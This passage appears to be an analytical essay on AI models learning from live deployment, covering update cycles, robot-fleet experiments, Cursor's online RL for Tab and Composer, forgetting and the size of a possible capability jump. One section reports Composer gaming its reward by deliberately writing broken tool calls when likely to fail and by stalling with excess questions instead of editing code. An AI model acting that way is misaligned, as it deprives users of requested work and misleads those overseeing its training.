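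Learning often takes several rounds, because the errors that remain after one round show up only when the updated model is used. If a task takes *w* days, its result takes another *f* days to arrive, and training and release take *u* days, then *R* rounds take *R* × (*w* + *f* + *u*) days. Running more copies of the model gives each round more examples and may reduce the number of rounds, but it doesn't shorten each round much. The first two rows below use update cycles reported by the coding company Cursor, and the other two are invented.

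| Kind of work | Time for one round | Time for 20 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suggesting the next edit to a programmer | 2 hours | 40 hours |
| Changing code on request | 5 hours | about 4 days |
| Judging a company's prospects for the next month | 30 days | about 20 months |
| Choosing whom to hire | 180 days | almost 10 years |

After the first 180 days, a company would have new results from hiring decisions to learn from every day, but each would concern a decision that a model made six months earlier. Experiments with old answers to math problems suggest that a good method can still learn from somewhat outdated data, and that a few large rounds can sometimes replace a thousand small ones. So the table's estimate of ten years is probably too pessimistic. The first 180 days are much harder to avoid without a backlog.

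Some work hardly runs in parallel, as in Kokotajlo's example of war. An AI provider with thousands of business customers could watch dozens of mergers at the same time, even though a single company may go through only one in ten years. Copies could practice many of the skills used in war during peacetime, such as repairing trucks and planning deliveries, but they would get very little practice at deciding when to retreat.

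Copies also learn the same things as one another. If 100,000 copies discover that a tax office's website rejects file names with spaces, the fleet has learned only one thing. For this reason, Patel expects the second thousand AI consultants to learn less than the first thousand. A huge fleet helps most with rare problems. A particular copy might never run into a mistake that comes up once in 50,000 tasks, but a fleet that does ten million tasks a day would run into it about 200 times daily.

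### Ninety-six robots in one working day

Robots provide the most direct test of how far a larger fleet speeds up learning. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), two-armed robots packed a phone, its case, a manual, a cable and a charger into a box and closed it, which took two to three minutes. All the robots used the same model, which people had already trained with demonstrations and corrections until it succeeded 79.2% of the time. After that, operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back.

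Each robot ran for the same amount of time, while the number of robots varied. Training with eight robots made the model worse. The model succeeded 86.7% of the time after training with 16 robots and 98.3% after training with 96. The tests used two robots that had not been part of the training, so the improvement carried over to other robots of the same type.

The run with 96 robots lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour off for lunch, and the robots made 9,834 attempts. One robot working the same hours each day would have needed more than three months to make as many. The experiment didn't compare the fleet with a single robot that worked for three months. The larger fleets had more experience than the smaller ones, so the results don't show whether the same amount of experience spread over a longer time would have taught the model more or less.

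More experience helped only when there was a good way to choose what to learn from it. The method looked at the last few seconds before a failure, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and trained more heavily on what the robots had done in those moments. When the 16-robot version trained on all its successes equally, it fell to 64.2%, well below where it had started.

Updating the robots at an intermediate rate worked best. With 16 robots, the model succeeded 75.0% of the time when the robots received new weights every 100 training steps, 86.7% when the interval was 500 steps, and 80.0% when it was 1,500. Very frequent updates may leave too little experience with each version. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so the smaller differences could be partly luck.

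In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a smaller fleet of 16 robots that restocked groceries, made tea and mixed cocktails, among other tasks. The model reached an average success rate of 95%, usually after a few hours of live practice. This speed depended partly on a stock of earlier data, which the model trained on first and kept training on alongside the new attempts.

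Both experiments suit a fleet unusually well. Each attempt lasts a few minutes, someone can see at once whether it worked, and a robot that fails, for example by dropping a phone, can try again with almost no loss. By contrast, an agent that insults a supplier may not get another chance with them.

### Cursor's autocomplete model

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI and has trained models on live use by paying customers. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next action and displays a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled more than 400 million requests a day. In October 2025, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* called Tab's training the first successful use of this kind of live reinforcement learning to improve a commercial service.

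The training has to teach the model both what to suggest and when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's scoring, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected score is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. The model therefore scores best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real scoring also accounts for the suggestion's length and for later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

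Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million would arrive in that time. Cursor collected fresh data for every step because its training method depends on on-policy data.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would now see 790 and accept about 253, while the number they rejected would fall from 750 to 537. Fewer unwanted suggestions make it easier to concentrate, but this improvement comes mostly from better timing and doesn't show that the model learned to write code it couldn't write before.

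### A new coding agent every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does more of the work itself. It reads files, runs commands and changes code when a user asks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained how Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond, for example whether they keep a change or complain about it.
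2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the responses into reward signals.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and makes the changes.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users, and the cycle starts again.

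Cursor chose live users because they are the hardest part of the job to simulate. A lab can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well, but not the programmer, who changes their mind or forgets to mention something important. This supports, at least in part, Reed's view that some experience has to come from real customers. But Composer got most of its training in simulated coding tasks, which Cursor says have worked very well.

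The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Even then, users' responses are so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to see any progress. It expects older data to make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the gains with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. With the improved Composer 1.5, changes to the code survived 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The company made these measurements itself, and they cover narrow outcomes. A faster answer isn't a new skill, and a code change can survive because nobody has yet noticed what is wrong with it. Cursor didn't report how many five-hour cycles produced these gains, so the results don't show how much Composer learns in a day.

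If live learning produced large gains in every cycle, users would probably have noticed a very different assistant within a week. The published figures look more like small refinements to a product that already worked. They don't rule out faster learning later, because Cursor was using an early method and judging success by a few simple signs of satisfaction.

### When the model learns the wrong lesson

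Composer also found ways to earn a better score without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer wrote a broken request to use a tool, such as a command that opens a file. Composer learned to write broken requests when it was likely to fail at the task, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.

The other case was harder to spot. Part of the score depended on the changes Composer made to the code, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky changes by asking the user questions. Some questions are useful when a request is unclear, but Composer asked more and more of them, and the share of sessions in which it changed any code began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed and changed the scoring.

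Cursor argues that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because users who want their work done will complain. Each trick then serves as a bug report for the training system. This works well when users can see the problem, but much less well when it appears months later, as when a hastily patched program breaks the first time somebody tries to extend it. A model that updates several times a day could go through hundreds of versions before anyone traced the damage to the model's habit.

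Learning may then go only as fast as the people who watch for such problems can work. They have to notice a strange trend, work out why it happened, and decide what to reward instead. With a thousand times as many users, they could see the trend sooner, but they would still have to understand it.

Longer tasks will slow the cycle too. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting a change. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background and hear from the user only every few hours, or less often. There will be less feedback, but it should be clearer because the user will judge a finished piece of work. So better agents may learn more slowly in calendar time, because people will trust them with longer tasks.

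### Which companies update their models this way

By December 2026, Cursor was still the clearest public example of regular weight updates from live use. SpaceX had bought the company and renamed the product Grok Build. Cursor's website lists a newer model, Composer 2.5, and still describes releasing an improved checkpoint several times a day, but the published A/B results are for Composer 1.5.

According to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), Elon Musk announced on February 17 that the new version of Grok, xAI's general-purpose chatbot, would improve every week based on use and feedback. A second test version came out about two weeks later. LatestLY reported that it followed instructions better, made fewer false statements about its own abilities and displayed scientific text more accurately. xAI could have made all of those changes with ordinary training between releases, so the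 announcement is weak evidence that Grok was learning from its users, and it doesn't show how fast any such learning was.

Grok 4.5 followed in July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceX said it had trained the model alongside Cursor, which could mean anything from sharing engineers to learning from programmers' sessions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear not to have announced regular weight updates from live use for their main models. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights behind each model name fixed, so it would have to give every such update a new name.

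Researchers outside these companies still see live experience as mostly wasted. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) described it as "entirely unexploited" by the usual training methods, in the same month that Cursor published its account of Composer. Their method extracts general lessons from a model's trajectories in live use and trains them into its weights, so later versions no longer need to read them.

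### Learning one user's preferences in ten sessions

A model may need much less experience to learn what a particular person likes. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains the model behind OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The model learns from whatever happens after each of its actions, such as a user's reply or an error message. A second model decides whether the action went well. If the reply contains advice, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model also writes a short hint. The system then trains the original model toward what it would have done if it had seen the hint.

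The test used three users, all played by another language model. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None mentioned these preferences in the first message of a session. The measure was how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply satisfied a user three times in a row.

| Method | Learning from all three users together | Learning from each user separately |
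|---|---:|---:|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 sessions | 15.0 sessions |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes, with the Mem0 memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Pooling three users' sessions reduced the number of sessions the full method needed by about a third, rather than the two-thirds expected if the gain had scaled with the number of users. When the agent learned from each user separately, notes worked about as quickly as changes to the weights, but pooling gave notes almost no speedup.

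Ten sessions might take a regular user a week, so this is fast learning, but the lessons were very simple. The teaching assistant, for example, was dissatisfied with any reply shorter than 100 tokens, and the student objected to bold text and numbered lists. A good human assistant would learn these things after one complaint. The experiment shows that a model can change its habits quickly in response to ordinary conversation, but it is weak evidence of how long a model would need to learn a subject like accounting.

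The same system also partly addresses the problem of late results. For agents that complete longer tasks with software tools, it scored each step as well as the final outcome, which raised performance from 0.19 to 0.25 on one set of tasks and from 0.31 to 0.33 on another. A judge that can recognize a good step can give feedback before the task ends. But judging a hiring decision this early would require already knowing what makes a good hire, which is much of what the learner is trying to find out.

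### What models forget as they learn

A model that learns quickly can also lose old skills quickly. At one update every five hours, a model has 144 versions in a month. If each update reduced its ability at some neglected task by only 0.1%, it would lose about 13% of that ability by the end of the month. A test that compared each version only with the one before might miss every step of the decline.

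*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight ways for a model to keep learning. Some rewrote the model's instructions or notes, some changed its weights, and some stored a compressed form of what it had read. The main comparisons all used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

One experiment used eight methods to teach a model three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, learned fastest in finance and improved the model's performance by almost 40%. Nearly all of that gain had disappeared after the biology stage. SDFT, a slower method, uses the model's previous version as a teacher, which discourages the model from changing too much. It was the only method that ended at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

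SDFT's cautious updates became a weakness when facts changed. Another experiment trained the model on three rounds of facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia, and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. SDFT struggled to learn the new facts, and its score on the unchanged ones fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, the method used in the experiments on stale data, best balanced learning the new facts with retaining the unchanged ones.

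GRPO did badly when the reward was unreliable. The model had to read companies' annual reports and predict whether each stock would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Unrelated news can easily make a sensible prediction wrong, and training on such results with GRPO made the model less accurate on both past and future years. SDFT raised its accuracy on future years to about 62%. All the outcomes were historical, so the model didn't have to wait for them. But in real work, slow feedback will often be noisy too, because more unrelated things can happen in six months than in an hour.

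The comparison used one small model, and a larger one might forget less. Still, no method did well at everything, and a shared model that works in thousands of occupations would encounter all of these conditions at once. It would have to update a tax rate, retain the rest of tax law, and avoid concluding much from one lucky investment. A company might therefore need different methods for different kinds of lesson, and a way to tell which kind each lesson is.

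Mixing some older data into the training is the usual remedy for forgetting, and it often works well. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a model that learned several tasks in sequence lost 21.9 percentage points on the earlier ones, but only 1.2 points when the training replayed old data at a rate of 10%. Replay was a less complete remedy on a stricter test, which checked whether a model that had learned to write code still gave exactly the same answers to a set of old questions. The share of identical answers fell from 100% to below 4% with plain training, and to about 74% with replay.

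Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks catastrophic forgetting will go away. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backprop. He has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so his forecast is partly about his own work.

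Until such a cure is found, a company that learns from live use has a reason to keep old records even if they contain nothing new. If it deleted them, it would have to find other examples to replay, or slow down and test each new version more carefully before releasing it.

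## How large the first jump would be beside the later climb

Firm A, the insurer that saved three years of its AI agents' work, had used AI at a steady rate, so a firm starting from nothing would need three years at that rate to collect as many records. Most AI companies' archives would take less time to match at today's rate of use, because their customers use AI so much more each year. A simple model can only illustrate how much difference this makes, because nobody has measured how much an old record helps a good learner.

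### When use keeps growing

Suppose use of an AI system grows at a steady rate *g* per year, and let *F* be a year's worth of use at the release-day rate. Use *t* years after release then runs at *F* × eᵍᵗ per year, with negative *t* for the years before release. Integrating from the distant past to release day gives total past use of *F* / *g*, which equals 1 / *g* years of use at the release-day rate.

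If an old record is worth, on average, a fraction *q* of a new one, the usable backlog is *q* × *F* / *g*. For example, *q* is 0.1 if the company may train on only a tenth of its records and those are as good as new ones, or if it may train on all of them but each is a tenth as useful. After *t* years of live use, the new experience comes to *F* × (eᵍᵗ − 1) / *g*. This equals the usable backlog when eᵍᵗ − 1 = *q*, which gives *t* = ln(1 + *q*) / *g*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

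*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, at the research group Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates how fast the capacity to run AI agents was growing. If use grew as fast as that capacity, *g* is ln 4.6, or about 1.53, and all past use equals about 240 days of use at the present rate. The table shows how long live use would take to match the backlog if the company had saved everything, and if it had saved only the last 30 days.

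| Worth of an old record (*q*) | Time to match the whole past | Time to match the last 30 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 166 days | 27 days |
| 0.1 | 23 days | 2.8 days |
| 0.01 | 2.4 days | 7 hours |

When old records are as good as new ones, the matching time is the time it takes for use to double. A company with a full archive of such records would have a real head start, since the backlog would still make up 88% of its learner's experience after a month of live use. With *q* at 0.1 the share would be 43%, and with *q* at 0.01 it would be 7%. In every case, live use would eventually contribute more experience than the backlog. The first year after release would bring 3.6 times as much experience as the entire past.

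Capacity is an imperfect measure of use, because chips can sit idle and companies grow at different rates. But Google's API traffic rose by almost the same factor in the year to October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, however, raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, and at that rate all past use would equal 382 days of use at the present level. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, which would lower the figure to 159 days.

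Past use is smallest relative to present use where agents have only recently caught on. Emberson measured use by OpenAI's own researchers in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At that pace, all their agents' past work would equal about 44 days of use at the present rate, and new use would match it in a month. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long agent sessions have grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominate model traffic. A company's records of agent work are therefore probably newer than its chat records, and fewer relative to present use.

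Growth in use after release noticeably shortens the matching time only for a high-quality backlog. If use stopped growing on release day, the matching times for a full archive would be 240, 24 and 2.4 days. For a poor backlog, the matching time depends almost entirely on *q*.

### When results arrive late

These figures assume that a record is useful as soon as someone makes it. In hiring, results may take 180 days to arrive. More than half of the backlog would then still lack results, but live use would also produce no results for the first 180 days. If the delay is *f*, the matching time becomes *f* + ln(1 + *q* × e⁻ᵍᶠ) / *g*.

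With *q* at 0.1, live use would now need 191 days to match the backlog, compared with 23 when results are immediate, and with *q* at 0.01 it would still need 181 days. A poor archive of old hiring decisions would therefore be the learner's best source for half a year, while an equally poor archive of code completions would matter little after a couple of days.

Old records are also more valuable when work is seasonal, because an accounting firm without them has to wait until December to see its agents close the year's books.

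### What the experience is worth

A worker with twice as much experience is rarely twice as good. A common way to describe these diminishing returns is a power law, in which the error rate is proportional to (*P* + *E*)⁻ᵇ. Here *P* is what the model already knows from earlier training, *E* is its new experience from the backlog and live use combined, and *b* sets how quickly errors fall. *P* and *E* must be in the same unit, such as days of present use.

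If *b* is 0.3, every tenfold increase in the total halves the errors. If *q* is 0.1, the backlog is worth 24 days. With these values, the next table gives the remaining errors as a percentage of those before release, for three levels of earlier training.

| Earlier training (*P*) | After the backlog | After 90 days of live use | After one year | Backlog's share of the year's gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
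| 1 day's worth | 38% | 23% | 13% | 71% |
| 100 days' worth | 94% | 78% | 50% | 13% |
| 10,000 days' worth | 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 3% |

The backlog is the same size in each row and supplies less than 3% of the experience the model has after a year. If the model starts with almost no experience of the work, the backlog multiplies that experience by 25 and removes most of its errors at once. Both the backlog and the first year of live use make little difference if earlier training has given the model a lot of relevant experience.

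Better records would matter most in the middle row. If each old record were as good as a new one, the backlog would account for 58% of that year's gain instead of 13%.

So the first jump can be large only in work that ordinary training covers badly but the records cover well. One insurer's private rules for handling claims are a good example, as are the awkward files that Harvey's agents learned to open. Programming is a less clear case, because AI companies hold more records of it than of almost anything else, but their models have also had more training in it. Jobs such as negotiating a merger are at the other extreme, and Reed may well be right that neither the training text nor the archive contains much about them. If so, the AI would have a lot to learn but very few records to start from.

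### The thousandth consultant and the millionth

Patel expects later AI consultants to learn less than the first thousand, and he asked whether a millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He said he would not be surprised if learning followed a power law in the number of copies. A million copies may soon exist, since Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models.

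One objection is that many jobs have a long tail of rare cases. An assistant can leave those to a person, but a system that replaces the person has to handle them. If so, even the billionth copy of an AI researcher might come across something useful that no other copy had seen.

Both sides could be right, because a long tail of rare cases can produce a power law. Suppose that after *n* tasks, the chance that the next one contains a situation no copy has seen is 1 / √*n*. (Something close to this happens if the second most common situation comes up a quarter as often as the most common one, the third a ninth as often, and so on.) That chance is 3.2% after 1,000 tasks and 0.1% after a million. The fleet learns almost nothing from the millionth task alone, as Patel suspects, but the 999,000 tasks after the first thousand together reduce the chance of a new situation by 97%.

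Those surprises can determine whether the system is useful. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and a single unfamiliar situation ruins it. A fleet that has done 1,000 tasks would complete about 4% of such projects, and one that has done a million would complete about 90%. The value of the system can therefore rise hugely late on, even as each additional task reduces errors by less.

In the first jump, then, a backlog is best at fixing common mistakes. If a situation comes up once a year on average at the present level of use, and use is growing 4.6-fold a year, there is only a 48% chance that even a complete archive of past use contains it. There is a 91% chance that it comes up in the year after release. If a job can't be handed over until the system has been exposed to such rare cases, most of the value will probably arrive with the later climb.

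Diminishing returns also limit the advantage a company gains from having more experience than its rivals. With *b* at 0.3, a company with twice its rival's total experience makes only 19% fewer errors. Patel noted that earlier supposed advantages of this kind, such as data from chat users, had done very little to reduce competition between the labs. A long tail would weaken his argument in work where the last few errors matter most.

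### How long the training would take

A backlog can produce a sudden gain only if a company can get through it quickly. The usual estimate of the computation needed for training is 6 × parameters (the model's weights) × tokens. When a model reads a token, each weight in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the network to calculate how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of six.

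Suppose the model uses 100 billion weights for each token and the company has picked out 10 trillion tokens of records. One pass over them takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their theoretical maximum, could do 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and finish the pass in about 42 hours.

AI companies have easily enough compute for the pass. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 80 times as many as the pass would take. The largest known data center has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and could finish the pass in under three hours at the same efficiency.

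Ten trillion tokens is a small selection, though. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated worldwide traffic at around 5 billion tokens a second, which adds up to 10 trillion in about half an hour. Much of that is agents rereading their own sessions, but a large company's full archive would still be far larger than 10 trillion tokens. Google's monthly traffic grew almost sevenfold in the year to May, so all its past traffic equals about six months at the May rate. Dividing that by 25 to account for rereading leaves roughly 800 trillion tokens.

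One pass over all the records would take about 140 days on the 100,000 chips, or nine days at the largest data center. A company would have a strong reason to choose its best records first, even if it had permission to use them all.

Computing power would become a serious obstacle if the learner needed far more computation for each experience, as Greenblatt cautions it might. At 100 times as much, the 42 hours would become 174 days, long enough that the gains would arrive as a climb instead of a jump.

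### From a trained model to a released one

Reading the old records might be the quickest part. The experiments on stale data suggest that a model learns better if it also makes fresh attempts at the saved requests. If the company chose 10 million requests and had the model try each one eight times, at 20,000 tokens per attempt, the model would write 1.6 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI estimated that about 48,000 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips running a large open model could generate 6 billion tokens a second with 25,000 tokens of context per request, or 500 million with 128,000 tokens of context. At the same speed per rack, 1,000 racks could produce all the attempts in about four hours with the shorter context and 43 hours with the longer one.

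The waiting between rounds could take longer. At 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's estimate, a model takes almost 10 minutes to write a 20,000-token attempt. If training takes 500 rounds, and each round has to wait for the updated model to finish its attempts, the writing alone takes more than three days, or 33 days if the attempts are ten times as long. Methods that need fewer rounds would shorten this wait, but extra chips would only allow more attempts in each round.

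The company then has to test the model and release it, perhaps to 1% of customers at first. Cursor tests each update within a five-hour cycle, but its updates are small. A model that had absorbed years of work in thousands of occupations would need much more checking. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for about four months before the public could. The testing and release times in these two schedules are invented.

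| Stage | Quick schedule | Slow schedule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training on 10 trillion tokens of records | 2 days (one pass) | 17 days (ten passes) |
| Fresh attempts | 3 days | 33 days |
| Testing | 7 days | 60 days |
| Staged release | 7 days | 30 days |
| Total | 19 days | 140 days |

Customers keep using the old model during the update. On the slow schedule, with use still growing 4.6-fold a year, 44% of all the experience accumulated by the end would have come in after training began. The company could start a second update immediately, with nearly as many new records to learn from as the first had.

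The jump and the climb may therefore be hard to tell apart. With *q* at 0.1, live use matches the backlog in 23 days, hardly longer than the quick schedule takes. A customer would see one improved model, then another with similar gains a few weeks later. The first update would probably stand out clearly from later ones only for a company that has a very good backlog or whose results are slow to appear.

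### Whether such a jump would count as sudden

Published definitions of a sudden gain measure either how long it takes or how much progress it contains. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes the best-known definition based on duration. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long AI would take to get from human level to radically superhuman. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

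By duration alone, the 42-hour training pass is fast in Bostrom's terms, the 140-day schedule is moderate, and the 19-day schedule falls in the gap between the two. But his terms describe progress to a fixed endpoint, while a jump from a backlog ends when the learner has no more lessons to draw from it, which could be far short of human level.

Bostrom also anticipated part of the stock view. He suggested that a human-level AI might improve very easily at first because civilization has already produced so much for it to read. A critic in the discussion below the guide replied that an AI would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and that such a gain can happen only once. This objection is strong for books and websites but weaker for records of AI at work, because many of those records are newer than the models that would learn from them, and providers have promised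 not to train on others.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, instead measures the amount of progress by how many years early an advance arrives compared with the earlier trend. If a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

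Few advances produce a jump of ten or more years of progress. AI Impacts looked at 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found one that large in 20 of them. AlexNet, the program that transformed image recognition in 2012, did not produce one, and neither did any advance in computer chess between 1984 and 2018.

A first jump from old records would probably fall well short too. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year. If multiplying a model's relevant experience by five also counts as roughly a year of progress, the 25-fold increase in the top row of the error table equals two years, and only in work the model hardly knew before. The middle row equals seven weeks and the bottom row half a day. To reach ten years, the usable backlog would have to provide almost ten million times as much relevant experience as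 the earlier training. These estimates of the jump are probably too high, since each real year of progress also included better algorithms.

The learner itself could add more, because it would also get more out of the old training text. If a 1,000-fold gain in sample efficiency counted like 1,000 times as much computing power, it would equal 4.3 years of progress. Adding the two years from the backlog makes a little over six. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that AI systems improving their own software would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Six years of progress in a few months would be very large by that standard, but still too small for AI Impacts' list.

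Rapid recent progress also makes it harder for any jump to qualify. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A sudden gain of 60 points would equal ten years of progress at the slower rate but just over four at the faster one.

Patel's fleet of copies makes little difference here. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the argument that a company could quickly run a huge number of copies of a new system, and answers that each copy usually replaces a system that was only slightly worse and already running in many copies. Running many copies may therefore make a jump bigger, but is unlikely to cause one. The same holds for a weak first learner, since it would replace a frozen model that millions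 of people already use.

How large a jump looks can depend more on the choice of measure than on the size of the advance. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar. The gain from on-the-job learning could likewise look large on one measure and small on another. In the 100-step project example, the share of steps that go wrong falls by about three percentage points, while the share of projects that succeed rises from 4% to 90%.
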